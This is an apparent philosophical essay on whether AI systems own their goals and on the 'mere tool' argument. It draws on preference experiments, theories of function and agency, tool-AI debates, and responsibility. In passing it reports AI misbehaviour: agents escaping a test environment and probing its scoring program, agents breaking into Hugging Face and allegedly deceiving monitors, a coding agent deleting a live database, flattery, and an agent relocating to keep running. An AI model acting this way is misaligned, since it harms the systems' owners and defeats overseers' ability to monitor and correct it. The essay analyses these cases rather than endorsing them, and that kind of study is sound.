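In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

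In the second experiment, each model chose which question to answer in each of 900 pairs. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers created others by letting models write freely and then working out what questions would have produced those texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all other kinds, including requests to explain concepts and fix computers. The models' choices therefore matched what they wrote freely, which is some evidence that the preference is stable across situations.

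More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. The evidence for greater coherence was weaker in a third experiment, on professional tasks. Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, and without those models the correlation weakened to −0.25 and was no longer significant.

Wang and colleagues call some of these preferences "private" because no developer seems to have wanted them. Companies sell chatbots partly to do tedious work, so they have no obvious reason to train an aversion to it. The researchers could not compare the models with versions that had only been pre-trained, so they cannot say where the aversion came from. Human writing, which is full of complaints about dull work, is one possible source.

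These preferences may be unplanned, like flattery that no developer wanted, but a preference does not become a system's own just because nobody intended it. For example, nobody intended Natalie to want to kill her neighbour, yet that desire is not her own.

The preferences may also be shallow. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted other choices of the same kind with an average accuracy of 94.4%. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to get better work out of the models and found no reliable effect. People generally try harder when they want the result. A ranking that predicts what a model picks, but not how hard it works, may be a habit of answering rather than a set of goals.

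### What coherence says about ownership

A system can have coherent preferences without owning any goal. A program that always picks the larger of two numbers makes choices that never form a cycle and that fit a utility function perfectly. Coherence is also irrelevant to a test based on how preferences were acquired, since Beth's preferences after the brainwashing are exactly as coherent as Ann's.

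Incoherence is better evidence, but only against ownership. If a supposed goal vanished whenever someone reordered the options, the system would have no stable goal to own. Moderate incoherence shows little, because people's choices also change with the wording of a question, and few would conclude from this that people have no values.

The experiments partly support one part of the structural test, since broad preferences in capable models are fairly stable, though finer ones depend on the task. Whether those preferences survive reflection is largely untested. Researchers could test this by showing a model its own inconsistent choices, letting it decide which to keep, and checking whether its later work follows that decision.

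### Could an AI revise its final goal?

Some philosophers think an installed goal could become a system's own if the system had the power to change it. Many writers on AI risk argue that a rational system would never use that power. It pursues its final goal for the goal's own sake and judges every action by it, including changing the goal. A system whose final goal is to make paper clips can foresee that fewer will be made if it gives up that goal, so it will keep it. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls this the finality argument.

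If the argument is right, the paper-clip system's goal is as stable as a goal can be, and the system would endorse it however long it reflected. This hardly supports the claim that the goal is the system's own, because the system would be using the goal to assess itself. Reflection tests a goal only when the agent has something else to judge it by.

Totschnig rejects the finality argument because he thinks a system's goals depend on its beliefs in two ways. First, its beliefs affect what the goal means. A superintelligent system might use up all the paper and all the people and go on making bent wires. Whether those wires were still paper clips would depend on a theory of what makes something a paper clip, and the system might change its theory as it learned more. Defining the goal in technical terms would not prevent this, because scientific terms depend on theories too. Someone ordered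 to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to abandon the order or guess what the person who gave it would have wanted.

Totschnig argues that a system with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would not adopt just any goal that people gave it.

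The argument about meaning is convincing within its limits, but reinterpreting an order is different from choosing one's own goal. The argument about worth does not establish that knowing something leads to caring about it. A system could understand that people see no value in endless paper clips and still make them. The lack of a justification would move it only if it wanted its goals to be justified. If training gave it that desire, its developers supplied the standard by which it revises all its other goals.

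### Agents that choose their own goals

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a rule by which an agent could choose goals for itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers specify the reward. Gershman's agent selects a goal, gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it, learns how to reach it, and then selects another.

It chooses by expected prediction error, which is how much better it will do at a goal than it currently expects:

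expected prediction error = actual value − estimated value

Here the value of a goal is the discounted reward that the agent will collect by pursuing it. Suppose there are three goals. The agent has mastered the first, which has an actual value of 0.9 and an estimated value of 0.9, so the error is 0. It cannot reach the second and estimates this correctly, so both values are 0 and the error is 0. The third has an actual value of 0.6, but the agent's estimate is only 0.2, so the error is 0.4 and the agent chooses this goal. As the agent learns, its estimate rises to 0.6 and the error falls to 0, so it stops choosing this goal. In practice the agent would have to predict the error, since it does not have the actual value in advance.

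Gershman compares this to children's play. In one experiment, researchers told some children to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one they could easily reach. Children invited to play preferred pencils they had to jump for. Choosing a high pencil was an inefficient way to get one, but once the children had chosen that goal, they pursued it sensibly.

The agent chose the third goal itself, and its choice depended on what it had already learned, so another agent with the same rule but a different past might have chosen differently. But an engineer wrote the rule, and Gershman points out that any problem of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a fixed reward by treating the agent's internal state as part of its environment. On that description, the agent has only ever had the one goal the engineer gave it, which is to be pleasantly surprised.

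If a system chooses its goals by a designed rule, one can object that the rule only moves the question of whose goals they are back a step. The same objection applies to people, who inherited their curiosity and learned many of their other standards from their parents. Kane wants people to be the original creators of their purposes. But to choose a purpose for a reason, a person needs some standard to choose by. If she must have chosen that standard too, she needed an earlier one, and since her life had a beginning, she can't have chosen the first. Any source of a first standard therefore moves the question back a step, and if that kept a system's later goals from being its own, it would keep ours from being our own too.

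The agent's ability to question the rule matters more. Someone who loves novelty may notice that she has abandoned three careers, and try to love it less because she also cares about her family's security. Gershman's agent has no comparable concern to weigh against surprise, so it can drop any particular goal but can never criticise how it picks them. A chatbot whose developers gave it both honesty and kindness could at least use each to criticise the other. By the structural test, the chatbot might have a better claim to its goals than an agent that chose all of its own.

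## Purposes that serve the thing's own upkeep

A system could choose a goal for itself and still gain nothing by reaching it. A chess program runs for just as long whether it wins or loses, but a squirrel that stores no nuts may starve. Some philosophers think this difference decides whether a purpose is a thing's own. On this self-maintenance account, a thing's purposes are its own when its activities help keep it in existence.

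### The watch and the tree

Kant drew a related distinction in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790). A thing has outer purposiveness if it is useful to something else. In cold countries, snow protects crops from frost and lets people travel by sleigh, and the sea carries in wood from warmer lands. But Kant thinks we can call these benefits purposes of nature only if the existence of the people who benefit is also a purpose of nature. He sees no reason why anyone had to live there.

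A thing has inner purposiveness, roughly, if it is "both cause and effect of itself", whether or not it is useful to anything else. A tree, for example, produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own material. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree produces leaves that keep it alive, so repeatedly stripping them off will kill it.

Each wheel in a watch is there to move the others, but a watchmaker made them all, following an idea of the whole. A watch does not replace its missing parts, repair itself or produce more watches. In both the watch and the tree, the parts serve the whole, but only the tree's parts produce one another.

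Kant held that the idea of a natural purpose is regulative, meaning that it guides our investigation of living things but does not explain what causes them. He did not conclude that trees really have purposes. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, defend a similar view of organisms as agents. They think that rational beings like us cannot avoid seeing goals in organisms, but that a goal is not a physical property like mass.

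### How a part gets its function

Many recent writers claim more than this. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) quote the passage on parts that produce one another, and use the word "closure" for the arrangement it describes. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) had already built a definition of function on closure, which they consider a fact about the system and not just a way of looking at it. A part has a function if and only if:

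- it helps to maintain the organisation of the system,
- that organisation helps to produce and maintain the part, and
- the system produces several distinct structures, which help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which brings nutrients to the cells and removes waste. This keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. The body also produces lungs, kidneys and other organs that do different work. Oxygen keeps the body alive too, but the body does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call oxygen useful rather than functional.

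A heart that has never pumped is a problem for this definition, because it does not help maintain anything. Mossio and colleagues therefore apply the definition to types of part. They group self-maintaining systems into classes by their organisation, and a heart is defective if it fails to do what hearts do in that class of system. They then need a way to tell that a defective heart is still a heart, the same difficulty Nanay raised for Dennett.

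The definition does not require a history of selection. Swampman's heart has no ancestors, but it is for pumping blood once it has begun to supply his body and his body has begun to renew it. An organ that selection favoured long ago but that no longer helps its bearer has lost its function.

### Does selection explain the wrong thing?

In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) argue that selected-effects theory is wrong to ground functions in past selection. They describe natural selection as a passive filter that does no physical work, so traits must already function before selection can favour them. Appealing to earlier rounds of selection does not help, because those also required traits that already functioned. They suggest defining a function by the work an organism currently does to counter its own tendency towards disorder.

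A defender of selected effects can accept that selection is a filter. A sieve explains why all the pebbles left in it are large, even though it doesn't make pebbles. The regress doesn't seem vicious either, since the earliest useful trait could have had a good effect without yet having a function. But this reply implies that a new organ that saves an animal's life has no function in that animal, however well it works. García-Valdecasas and Deacon's position is stronger here, because it is natural to say that the organ is already doing something for its bearer.

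The criticism does not apply neatly to neural networks, because gradient descent rewrites a network's weights and so does more than filter. But the developer owns the computers that do this work, and the network does not build or power them. If a thing's functions come from the work it does to preserve itself, then training does not give a network any functions.

### Three conditions for an agent

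Closure gives functions to parts. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions that a whole system must meet to be an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues call one condition for agency individuality. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by constantly rebuilding its own membrane. A gas in a jar doesn't meet this condition because the jar sets its limits. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that people give an artifact its identity, while an organism's identity is its own. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually call robots agents only because the parts hold together and the whole does something an observer finds useful.

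Another condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions under which they affect each other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

These equations treat the two sides alike. An agent differs from its environment because it can, at certain times, change some of the conditions in *Q*. If *p* stands for those conditions, then:

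Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

A diver who pushes off from a cliff uses her muscles to break contact with the ground, and gravity does nearly all the rest. Someone who slips falls in almost the same way, but did not cause the loss of contact. This is why Barandiaran and colleagues do not define action by how much energy the agent spends. A gliding bird also acts when it adjusts its wings slightly, though the wind carries it.

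The remaining condition is normativity. The system must regulate its interactions by a standard that comes from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by that standard. For a living cell the basic standard is staying alive, which no designer imposed. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
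|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Lola S., 2024) applies the same conditions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT fails individuality because its activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It fails normativity because it does not generate its own norms or goals, and it partly fails asymmetry because it does not start and sustain its interactions. The paper calls it a "library-that-talks", though one that can take part in tasks with a purpose built into them. An agent that works for hours after one instruction does better on asymmetry than a chatbot that only answers questions,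 but this does not help it meet the other two conditions.

### Acquired preferences and inherent values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues from the same tradition that AI systems have no values of their own. Organisms constantly rebuild their components, which biologists call autopoiesis, and they die if this process stops. He thinks value begins with the difference between what helps the process and what threatens it. Evolution has given organisms internal checks that act before natural selection does. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

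An AI system does not produce its own components. It needs electricity and cooling, which the staff and hardware of a data centre provide, and Heylighen says that these needs play no role in the AI's decisions. If the power failed, the AI would stop without trying to restore it. He concludes that AI systems have preferences learned from human writing and feedback, but no inherent values. Any goals they form serve a goal that a user gave them.

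The mere-tool argument reaches a similar conclusion, but here the system is disqualified because it doesn't produce its own components, not because people made it. A language model that came together by accident would also be disqualified, while a cell that chemists built from scratch could qualify.

The claim about power failures is less secure. Suppose an agent running a long research project learns that its data centre will lose power overnight. It might move its work to another data centre because the project would otherwise stop. Heylighen could fairly reply that the agent is protecting the project, not itself. But he would then be granting that power supplies can play a role in an AI's decisions, and his argument would have to depend on why the system keeps itself running rather than on whether it does.

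A chatbot's usefulness can also help keep it in existence, since customers pay for good answers and the company spends some of that money on the chatbot's computers. Mossio and colleagues allow for such indirect contributions. They suggest that the sound of a heartbeat might have a secondary function because it helps doctors diagnose disease and so keep the heart working. But in the chatbot's case, the company is what maintains itself. If the chatbot has a function for this reason, it has it as part of the company, as a heart does in a body, and a part need not have goals.

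### Does a candle flame qualify?

A candle flame helps to maintain itself by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, vaporising wax, and setting up air currents that draw in oxygen and remove combustion products. Mossio and colleagues deny that the flame's components have functions, because they all combine to produce a single structure. A flame has no parts that differ from each other as a heart differs from a lung. It also seems to fail the asymmetry condition, since it does not adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. Heylighen adds that an external force drives a flame, whereas organisms have an inner drive to repair and maintain themselves.

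A candle flame has neither organs nor goals, but Mossio and colleagues accept that it has a norm, because it must behave in a certain way or go out. This is hard to believe. When a draught blows out a candle, the flame has not failed at anything. The flame will go out unless it vaporises wax, but this does not imply that it is *supposed* to vaporise wax.

The same doubt applies to organisms. Searle held that when we say the heart's function is to pump blood, we add our own judgment that survival is good. Mossio and colleagues would answer that observers do not need to add anything, because the system's existence depends on what it does. But the flame's existence also depends on what it does, and nothing matters to a flame. Something else must explain why survival matters to an animal, and its more complex organisation does not obviously do so. Garson similarly objects that closure is present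 in many simple systems that do not seem to be alive.

### Organs that do not maintain their bearer

Semen does nothing to keep a male mammal alive. His body produces it, but it helps to create a different body, so it seems to have no function in either one. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues accepted that reproductive traits have no function in the individual, but suggested they might have one in a larger system, such as a lineage or an ecosystem.

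The philosopher Craig Delancey criticised earlier proposals of this kind in 2006. He argued that a species is not the right sort of system, since it lacks a clear boundary and a stable form. He instead proposed two definitions of function, one for traits that sustain themselves within an organism and another for traits that produce new instances of themselves in other organisms.

In *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) try to keep a single definition. They point out that an animal replaces its matter and changes its shape as it develops, yet we count it as one self-maintaining system because each stage passes its organisation on to the next through a material connection. A parent also passes its organisation on to its offspring, and part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring's. They conclude that parent and offspring together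 form one self-maintaining organisation that outlasts them both. Semen helps maintain that organisation, so it has a function.

Counting an organism's offspring as part of the organism saves the definition, but makes it harder to say whose purposes are whose. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. If spawning serves the salmon's own upkeep only because "the salmon" includes its young, we can no longer use the definition to tell which purposes belong to the individual fish. One could reply that spawning is the lineage's purpose, but the individual fish carries it out.

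A chatbot might write the text that developers use to train its successor, and the successor might behave much like it. But only information passes between the two, and Saborido and colleagues require a material connection, so by their standard the chatbots do not form one self-maintaining organisation.

### A robot that repairs itself

Heylighen does not think a robot body would be enough to give an AI inherent values. Apart from its sensors, a robot consists of hard, inert material, and it needs only electricity from outside. He allows that something other than a biological organism might have feelings, but says we are not yet ready to build a self-producing system as complex and sensitive as an organism.

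How close a robot comes to meeting the three conditions for having parts with functions depends on how much of itself it maintains. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger maintains its power supply but none of its parts. A robot that fits spare motors from a warehouse maintains its organisation, though a factory still makes the motors. A robot that mined ore, made its own motors and circuits, and used them to replace the old ones would meet all three conditions, because its arms would help to keep it running, it would produce its arms, and its other parts would do different jobs. Saborido and colleagues quote the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, who says that "even a non-organic self-reproducing system" could have a good of its own.

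One could object that the robot is not fragile enough to have purposes of its own. If someone switches it off for a year, it will probably start again, whereas an animal whose metabolism stops will usually die. Jonas thought that organisms have purposes because, unlike a lump of metal, they must keep acting to exist. But the difference between the robot and an organism is partly one of speed, since a robot that never repaired itself would eventually rust away. Some organisms can also survive a long pause, such as tardigrades, microscopic animals that can dry out, almost stop their metabolism, and revive years later.

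Under Mossio and colleagues' definition, whether this robot passes depends on how its parts maintain one another, not on what its designer intended. Kant is stricter, because he says that a natural purpose must be possible without the concepts of a rational being outside it. Yet once the robot has replaced every part, it contains no part that its designer made, although she did supply the plan.

A designer's intention still sets a separate standard. Dennett's survival robot was supposed to protect a sleeping man. If it also repaired and powered itself, then on a self-maintenance account finding energy would be one of the robot's own purposes, but protecting the man would not, because the robot would last at least as long without him. This is an odd result if the robot spends centuries planning how to keep him safe and looks for energy only to protect him.

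### Persistent goals without self-maintenance

An autopilot can hold a ship on course through changing winds without doing anything to maintain itself. It nearly meets the definition of an agent that Desmond and Huneman propose for organisms, since that definition does not mention upkeep. They require that a system have a purpose, maximise the realisation of that purpose as its environment changes, and be a cause of this itself. They admit there is disagreement about what the last requirement involves. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to repair software is a stronger example, because its training has instrumental sensitivity and it may try one approach after another until the code works. The model's survival need not depend on whether the repair succeeds.

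People can have goals of their own that do not help keep them alive. A hunger striker, for example, may starve herself for a cause, and that goal is clearly hers. A defender of the self-maintenance account could say that a system's goals are not its own if they do not help maintain it, but the same reasoning would imply that the hunger striker's goal is not her own.

Barandiaran and colleagues' account can accommodate the hunger striker because it allows norms to be only indirectly connected with biological survival, or to belong to other self-sustaining forms of life, including psychological and cultural ones. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) likewise traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of cells, to human autonomy. On this broader view, the hunger strike may help sustain the striker's commitments and her identity as a member of a movement,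 even while it destroys her body.

The broader view makes it harder to exclude AI systems. Suppose an agent keeps notes on a project and reads them each time it starts work. The notes lead it to continue the project, and continuing leads it to write more notes, so the pattern helps to maintain itself. One could reply that the agent's existence does not depend on this pattern, whereas the striker's commitments belong to a living person who can suffer for them. But this reply relies on her being alive or able to suffer, not on whether the pattern sustains itself.

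If a goal belongs to a system only when it serves the system's biological upkeep, then a hunger striker's goal is not her own, which is implausible. Self-maintenance may better explain how things can go well or badly *for* a system, which bears on its moral standing, than which goals belong to it. Starving is bad for the striker even if it advances her goal, and losing every game does not harm a chess program.

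## What follows for calling an AI system a mere tool

People who call an AI system a mere tool are usually making a further claim. They may mean that it will not act against anyone, that only people are to blame for what it does, or that nobody can wrong it. A well-known early version of the argument did not depend on where a system's goals came from.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings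 or ignore it.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as both starting by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then reports the result in a form people can use, while an agent carries out the action. He thought that even a very advanced AI would have "no motivations" if it only reported, and that saying it wanted something would be a category error. It might misunderstand a question, but people would have no reason to expect it to trick them.

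This argument concerns what a program does with its result. People choose the quantity in both cases, so who chose it doesn't distinguish the two. A program that took its goal entirely from its user and then acted on that goal would be an agent by Karnofsky's definition.

Critics replied that reporting is also a way of acting. For example, if someone asks a system whether a bank will fail, answering yes might start a panic that makes the bank fail. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a system's answers might manipulate people into asking it easier questions. Defenders of tool AI answered that a tool would normally work out its answer without considering the effects of giving it. That is true of Google Maps but less clearly true of a chatbot trained on people's ratings, because that training rewards replies for their effect on readers.

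The idea of useful AI without a single goal-directed agent has persisted, for example in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. But developers have built many systems that do more than report information. A coding agent runs the commands it writes, so it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, and calling it a mere tool requires a different sense of "tool".

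### From "given by others" to "pursues none"

In a 2012 online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, the original poster suggested instead that an agent has its own goals, while a tool has a goal "set by someone else". The poster also raised a difficulty with this definition. If engineers order one machine to pursue a goal and program another to pursue the same goal, it is hard to see why only the second should be an agent. One participant replied that the distinction was between reporting a plan and acting on it, and that whose goal it was made no difference.

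The same disagreement appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks, including the risk that AI would pursue its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. A summary of the experts' comments mentioned one who thought harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals".

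Another expert objected that this takes too human a view of goals, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database to complete an item on a checklist. The agent had written the checklist itself to carry out a person's request. The expert calls the item "still an AI goal", and one that conflicts with a human goal, even if the agent did not come to have it as a person would.

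The two remarks are compatible. The first explains where a model's tendencies come from, and the second describes what an agent does once it has them. They conflict only if a tendency that people imprinted cannot also be a goal that the system pursues, which is what the mere-tool argument assumes. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. People design, train and deploy every AI system.
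2. All of its goals therefore come from people.
3. It therefore has no goals of its own.
4. A system with no goals of its own pursues nothing.
5. An AI system therefore pursues nothing, and is a mere tool.
6. A mere tool cannot act against people, bear responsibility or have moral standing.

The phrase "no goals of its own" changes meaning between lines 3 and 4. In line 3 it can mean only that the system's goals came from others, because line 2 supports nothing stronger. Line 4 is false unless the phrase means that the system has no goals at all. A system can have goals that came from others, just as someone who rents a furnished flat has furniture to use that she doesn't own.

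A defender could instead use one of the tests of ownership that philosophers have proposed, such as whether a goal survives reflection. An AI system might well fail such a test, but the reason would be how it works now or how it acquired the goal, not the mere fact that people supplied it.

Line 2 is also doubtful, since training can produce behaviour that neither developers nor users wanted. Even if every goal did come from people, the three conclusions in line 6 would still need separate arguments.

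### A homing missile and safety

A homing missile pursues its target even though that target comes entirely from people. One commenter replying to Karnofsky listed trading programs and guided missiles with autopilots as machines that people had already given agency, because agency makes them faster and more capable.

Many missiles steer by a method called proportional navigation. If the direction from a missile to an aircraft stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. The missile therefore turns whenever that direction changes:

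missile's turning rate = *N* × rate at which the direction to the target changes

Engineers usually set *N* between 3 and 5. If *N* is 3 and the pilot's swerve changes the direction from the missile to her plane by 2 degrees per second, the missile turns by 6 degrees per second until that direction is steady again. People chose the target, the rule and the value of *N*, but knowing this doesn't help the pilot, because the missile will respond to her next swerve in the same way.

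One could deny that the missile has a goal in the strict sense, since it follows a fixed rule, like a thermostat, and fails Butlin's test because it has learned nothing. A more advanced missile could predict the aircraft's path, compare several courses and choose the one that leads to a hit. It would then choose its turns for their effects. This difference would matter to the pilot only if it made the missile harder to escape, and the missile's target would be just as derived as before.

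The purpose people gave a machine may not be a good guide to what it will do. Suppose a crew fires a heat-seeking missile at an enemy aircraft. The missile's sensor responds to heat, so it may instead follow a burning flare that the pilot dropped to draw it off. It could also follow a friendly aircraft. Someone who assumed the missile was safe for friendly aircraft because it was meant for enemies would be relying on the crew's intentions when she needed to know what the sensor responds to.

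AI agents add a further difficulty, because people use them to avoid specifying every step. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if its passenger had to describe each action needed to reach her destination. They say that people mostly still set AI systems' end goals from outside, but that nothing in the idea of agency requires this. Even when people do set the end goal, the system's choice of means may surprise them. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that in August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that agents which had left their test environment were apparently trying to learn how its scoring program worked, an aim nobody had assigned them.

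The mere-tool argument counts against some fears. A missile does not resent its makers or want revenge, and nothing about how people build AI systems gives us reason to expect those motives. It also helps that engineers can decide what to install, such as a mechanism that destroys a missile when the crew sends a signal. But the signal protects people because the missile responds to it, and a missile without this mechanism would have a target that was just as derived.

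### Who is responsible

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa (2021) argues that only people are morally responsible for what AI systems do. She accepts that a learning system can find its own way to a goal and set further goals, but holds that these further goals are sub-goals of the ones people set through its design. In her view, such a system has a minimal kind of agency, whereas human adults can also act on goals of their own.

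Her main example is software that monitors mental health and learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk that the user will harm himself and advise him accordingly. Popa argues that we cannot explain this caution by the workings of the software alone. It makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

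Suppose the software later marks a user as recovered too early and stops making recommendations, and he falls ill again. Popa would trace responsibility to the designers and programmers, and possibly to the medical professionals who judged the software suitable for the user.

Popa is responding to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Programmers cannot check or control everything such a machine learns to do, so it seems unfair to blame them for all of it, and there may be nobody else to blame. Popa answers that the gap appears only if we look at the machine's operations and ignore the human goals behind it. We may never learn which of the monitoring software's calculations went wrong, but we can still see that it failed to do what people built it for.

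This answer works well when a system fails at its assigned task, but less well for aims that no designer intended. For example, a chatbot's unplanned flattery is not a sub-goal of honest assistance, since it defeats honesty. An agent that studies the program that scores it may be pursuing a sub-goal of getting a high score, but the people who set the test wanted to measure its abilities, and a score it got by cheating would not do that.

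Popa's second condition is that a machine should respect other norms and values as well as serve the goals people built it for. She considers a toy robot, one of Matthias's examples, that learns to run around the flat, collides with a child and injures her. Running around may have served the goal of entertaining the child, but the designers should have made sure the robot was safe. In the same way, developers can be responsible for a chatbot's flattery, even if it was not a sub-goal of anything they wanted, because they should have checked what the ratings rewarded. These cases are therefore less of a problem for Popa's conclusion about responsibility than for her claim about goals.

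A smaller gap in responsibility may remain. Popa agrees that we should not blame people for what they could not fully control, and that designers may fail to anticipate a problem the first time. If a Mars rover falls into a hole in a way nobody could have foreseen, its designers should improve the next one, but it is not obvious that they were at fault.

The origin of a goal does not determine whether the one pursuing it is responsible. A hired killer gets his target from a client but is still responsible for the murder. A wolf does not get its goals from any person, and nobody holds it responsible for killing a sheep. The killer, unlike the wolf, can understand the reasons against what he is doing and act on them. If AI systems are not responsible for what they do, they probably lack this ability too, and the fact that people supplied their goals is irrelevant.

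The example of the hired killer also shows that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, since his guilt does not reduce his client's. So even if an AI system had goals of its own, that would not excuse its makers, just as a tiger's desire to escape does not excuse a zoo that left the cage open.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026 has a similar structure. It concerns a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state relies on a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also asks the court to end a public nuisance (an interference with rights a community shares). It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and the surrender of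 any profits from the practices.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California describes the company's models as active, alleging that they "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But its legal claims are about the company, which it alleges knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

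OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that the company had created a framework to identify when agents act in ways that do not match its instructions or goals. The state may lose, but its case does not depend on whose goal the agents were pursuing. The state could still argue that OpenAI should have expected and prevented what the agents did, whether a court found that they had departed from the company's goals or that they had no goals at all.

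### Whether functions give a thing interests

Something has moral standing if we owe it consideration for its own sake. Many philosophers think this requires having interests, meaning that things can go well or badly *for* it. The mere-tool argument implies that an AI system has no interests, because people gave it all its purposes.

The philosopher John Basl has asked whether having functions could be enough for something to have interests. He starts with plants. Some environmental ethicists hold that a tree has interests although it feels nothing, since drought is bad for the tree and not just for people who enjoy its shade. They then have to explain why drought is bad for the tree, and one answer is that it stops the roots and leaves from performing the functions that natural selection gave them.

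Artifacts can also get functions from selection, as when a factory keeps copying the corkscrew that works best. If functions give a tree interests, then rust is against the interests of a corkscrew. Basl argues that people who base a tree's interests on its functions have no good reason to treat artifacts differently. In a 2014 paper, he was willing to grant that current machines have such interests, but argued that we need not care about them. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), he argued that functions alone do not give a tree moral standing, since hardly anyone thinks we owe a corkscrew anything for its own sake.

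An environmental ethicist could reply that a tree, unlike a corkscrew, maintains itself. This may be a good reply for trees, but anyone who makes it concedes that functions from selection are not enough to give something interests, so it would not extend to a trained network. If those functions were enough, developers who trained a chatbot to stop flattering people might be acting against its interests, because they would be stopping some of its parts from doing what earlier training had shaped them to do.

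The mere-tool argument may therefore be right that today's AI systems lack moral standing, but its reason is wrong. A corkscrew has no standing because nothing matters to it, and that would still be true if it had grown naturally. People bred a herding dog's drive into it, and the dog suffers when its owner shuts it up all day, so people can owe something to a being even if they created its purposes.

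Pursuing a goal does not seem to be enough for standing either, since a missile that misses its target is no worse off. Many philosophers think standing requires conscious experience. Others think desires might be enough, but Butlin doubts that some systems have desires, even though he counts them as agents.

One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues warned that treating advanced AI systems as "mere tools, without regard for their potential sentience" could normalise a moral catastrophe. Another put the chance that developers would build systems capable of suffering at about one in a million, but added that doing so might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming has. The two disagree about how much weight to give the possibility of sentience, and neither mentions who gave the systems their goals.

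### Alternatives to "tool or agent"

The mere-tool argument assumes that a tool cannot pursue goals, but Aristotle says in the *Politics* that some tools are lifeless and others are living. For a ship's pilot, for example, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the lookout is a living one. Aristotle also calls a slave a living tool, and remarks that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

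Calling something a tool can describe how someone uses it without describing what it is like. Enslaved people whose masters used them as tools still had goals, often including escape. In this sense, a coding agent can be a tool and also pursue the goal of repairing a program.

Aristotle used the idea of a living tool to defend slavery, partly by claiming that some people were by nature unable to deliberate for themselves. He was wrong about them, and his mistake suited those who profited from slavery. Slavery is a terrible wrong because its victims are people with lives of their own. Calling a chatbot a living tool can also mislead, because it suggests, without evidence, that the chatbot has a life of its own too.

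#### Degrees of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the single question of whether a system is an agent with five dimensions of agency. The table applies them to a chatbot that only answers prompts, a game-playing system that learned from reward, and the simple homing missile. Dung discusses systems like the first two, and the last column extends the same dimensions to the missile.

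| Dimension | What it measures | Chatbot | Game player | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances | Minimal | Yes | Minimal |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour, and relying on learning | Lacks the minimum, since it waits for a prompt | Yes | Lacks the minimum, since someone must launch it |
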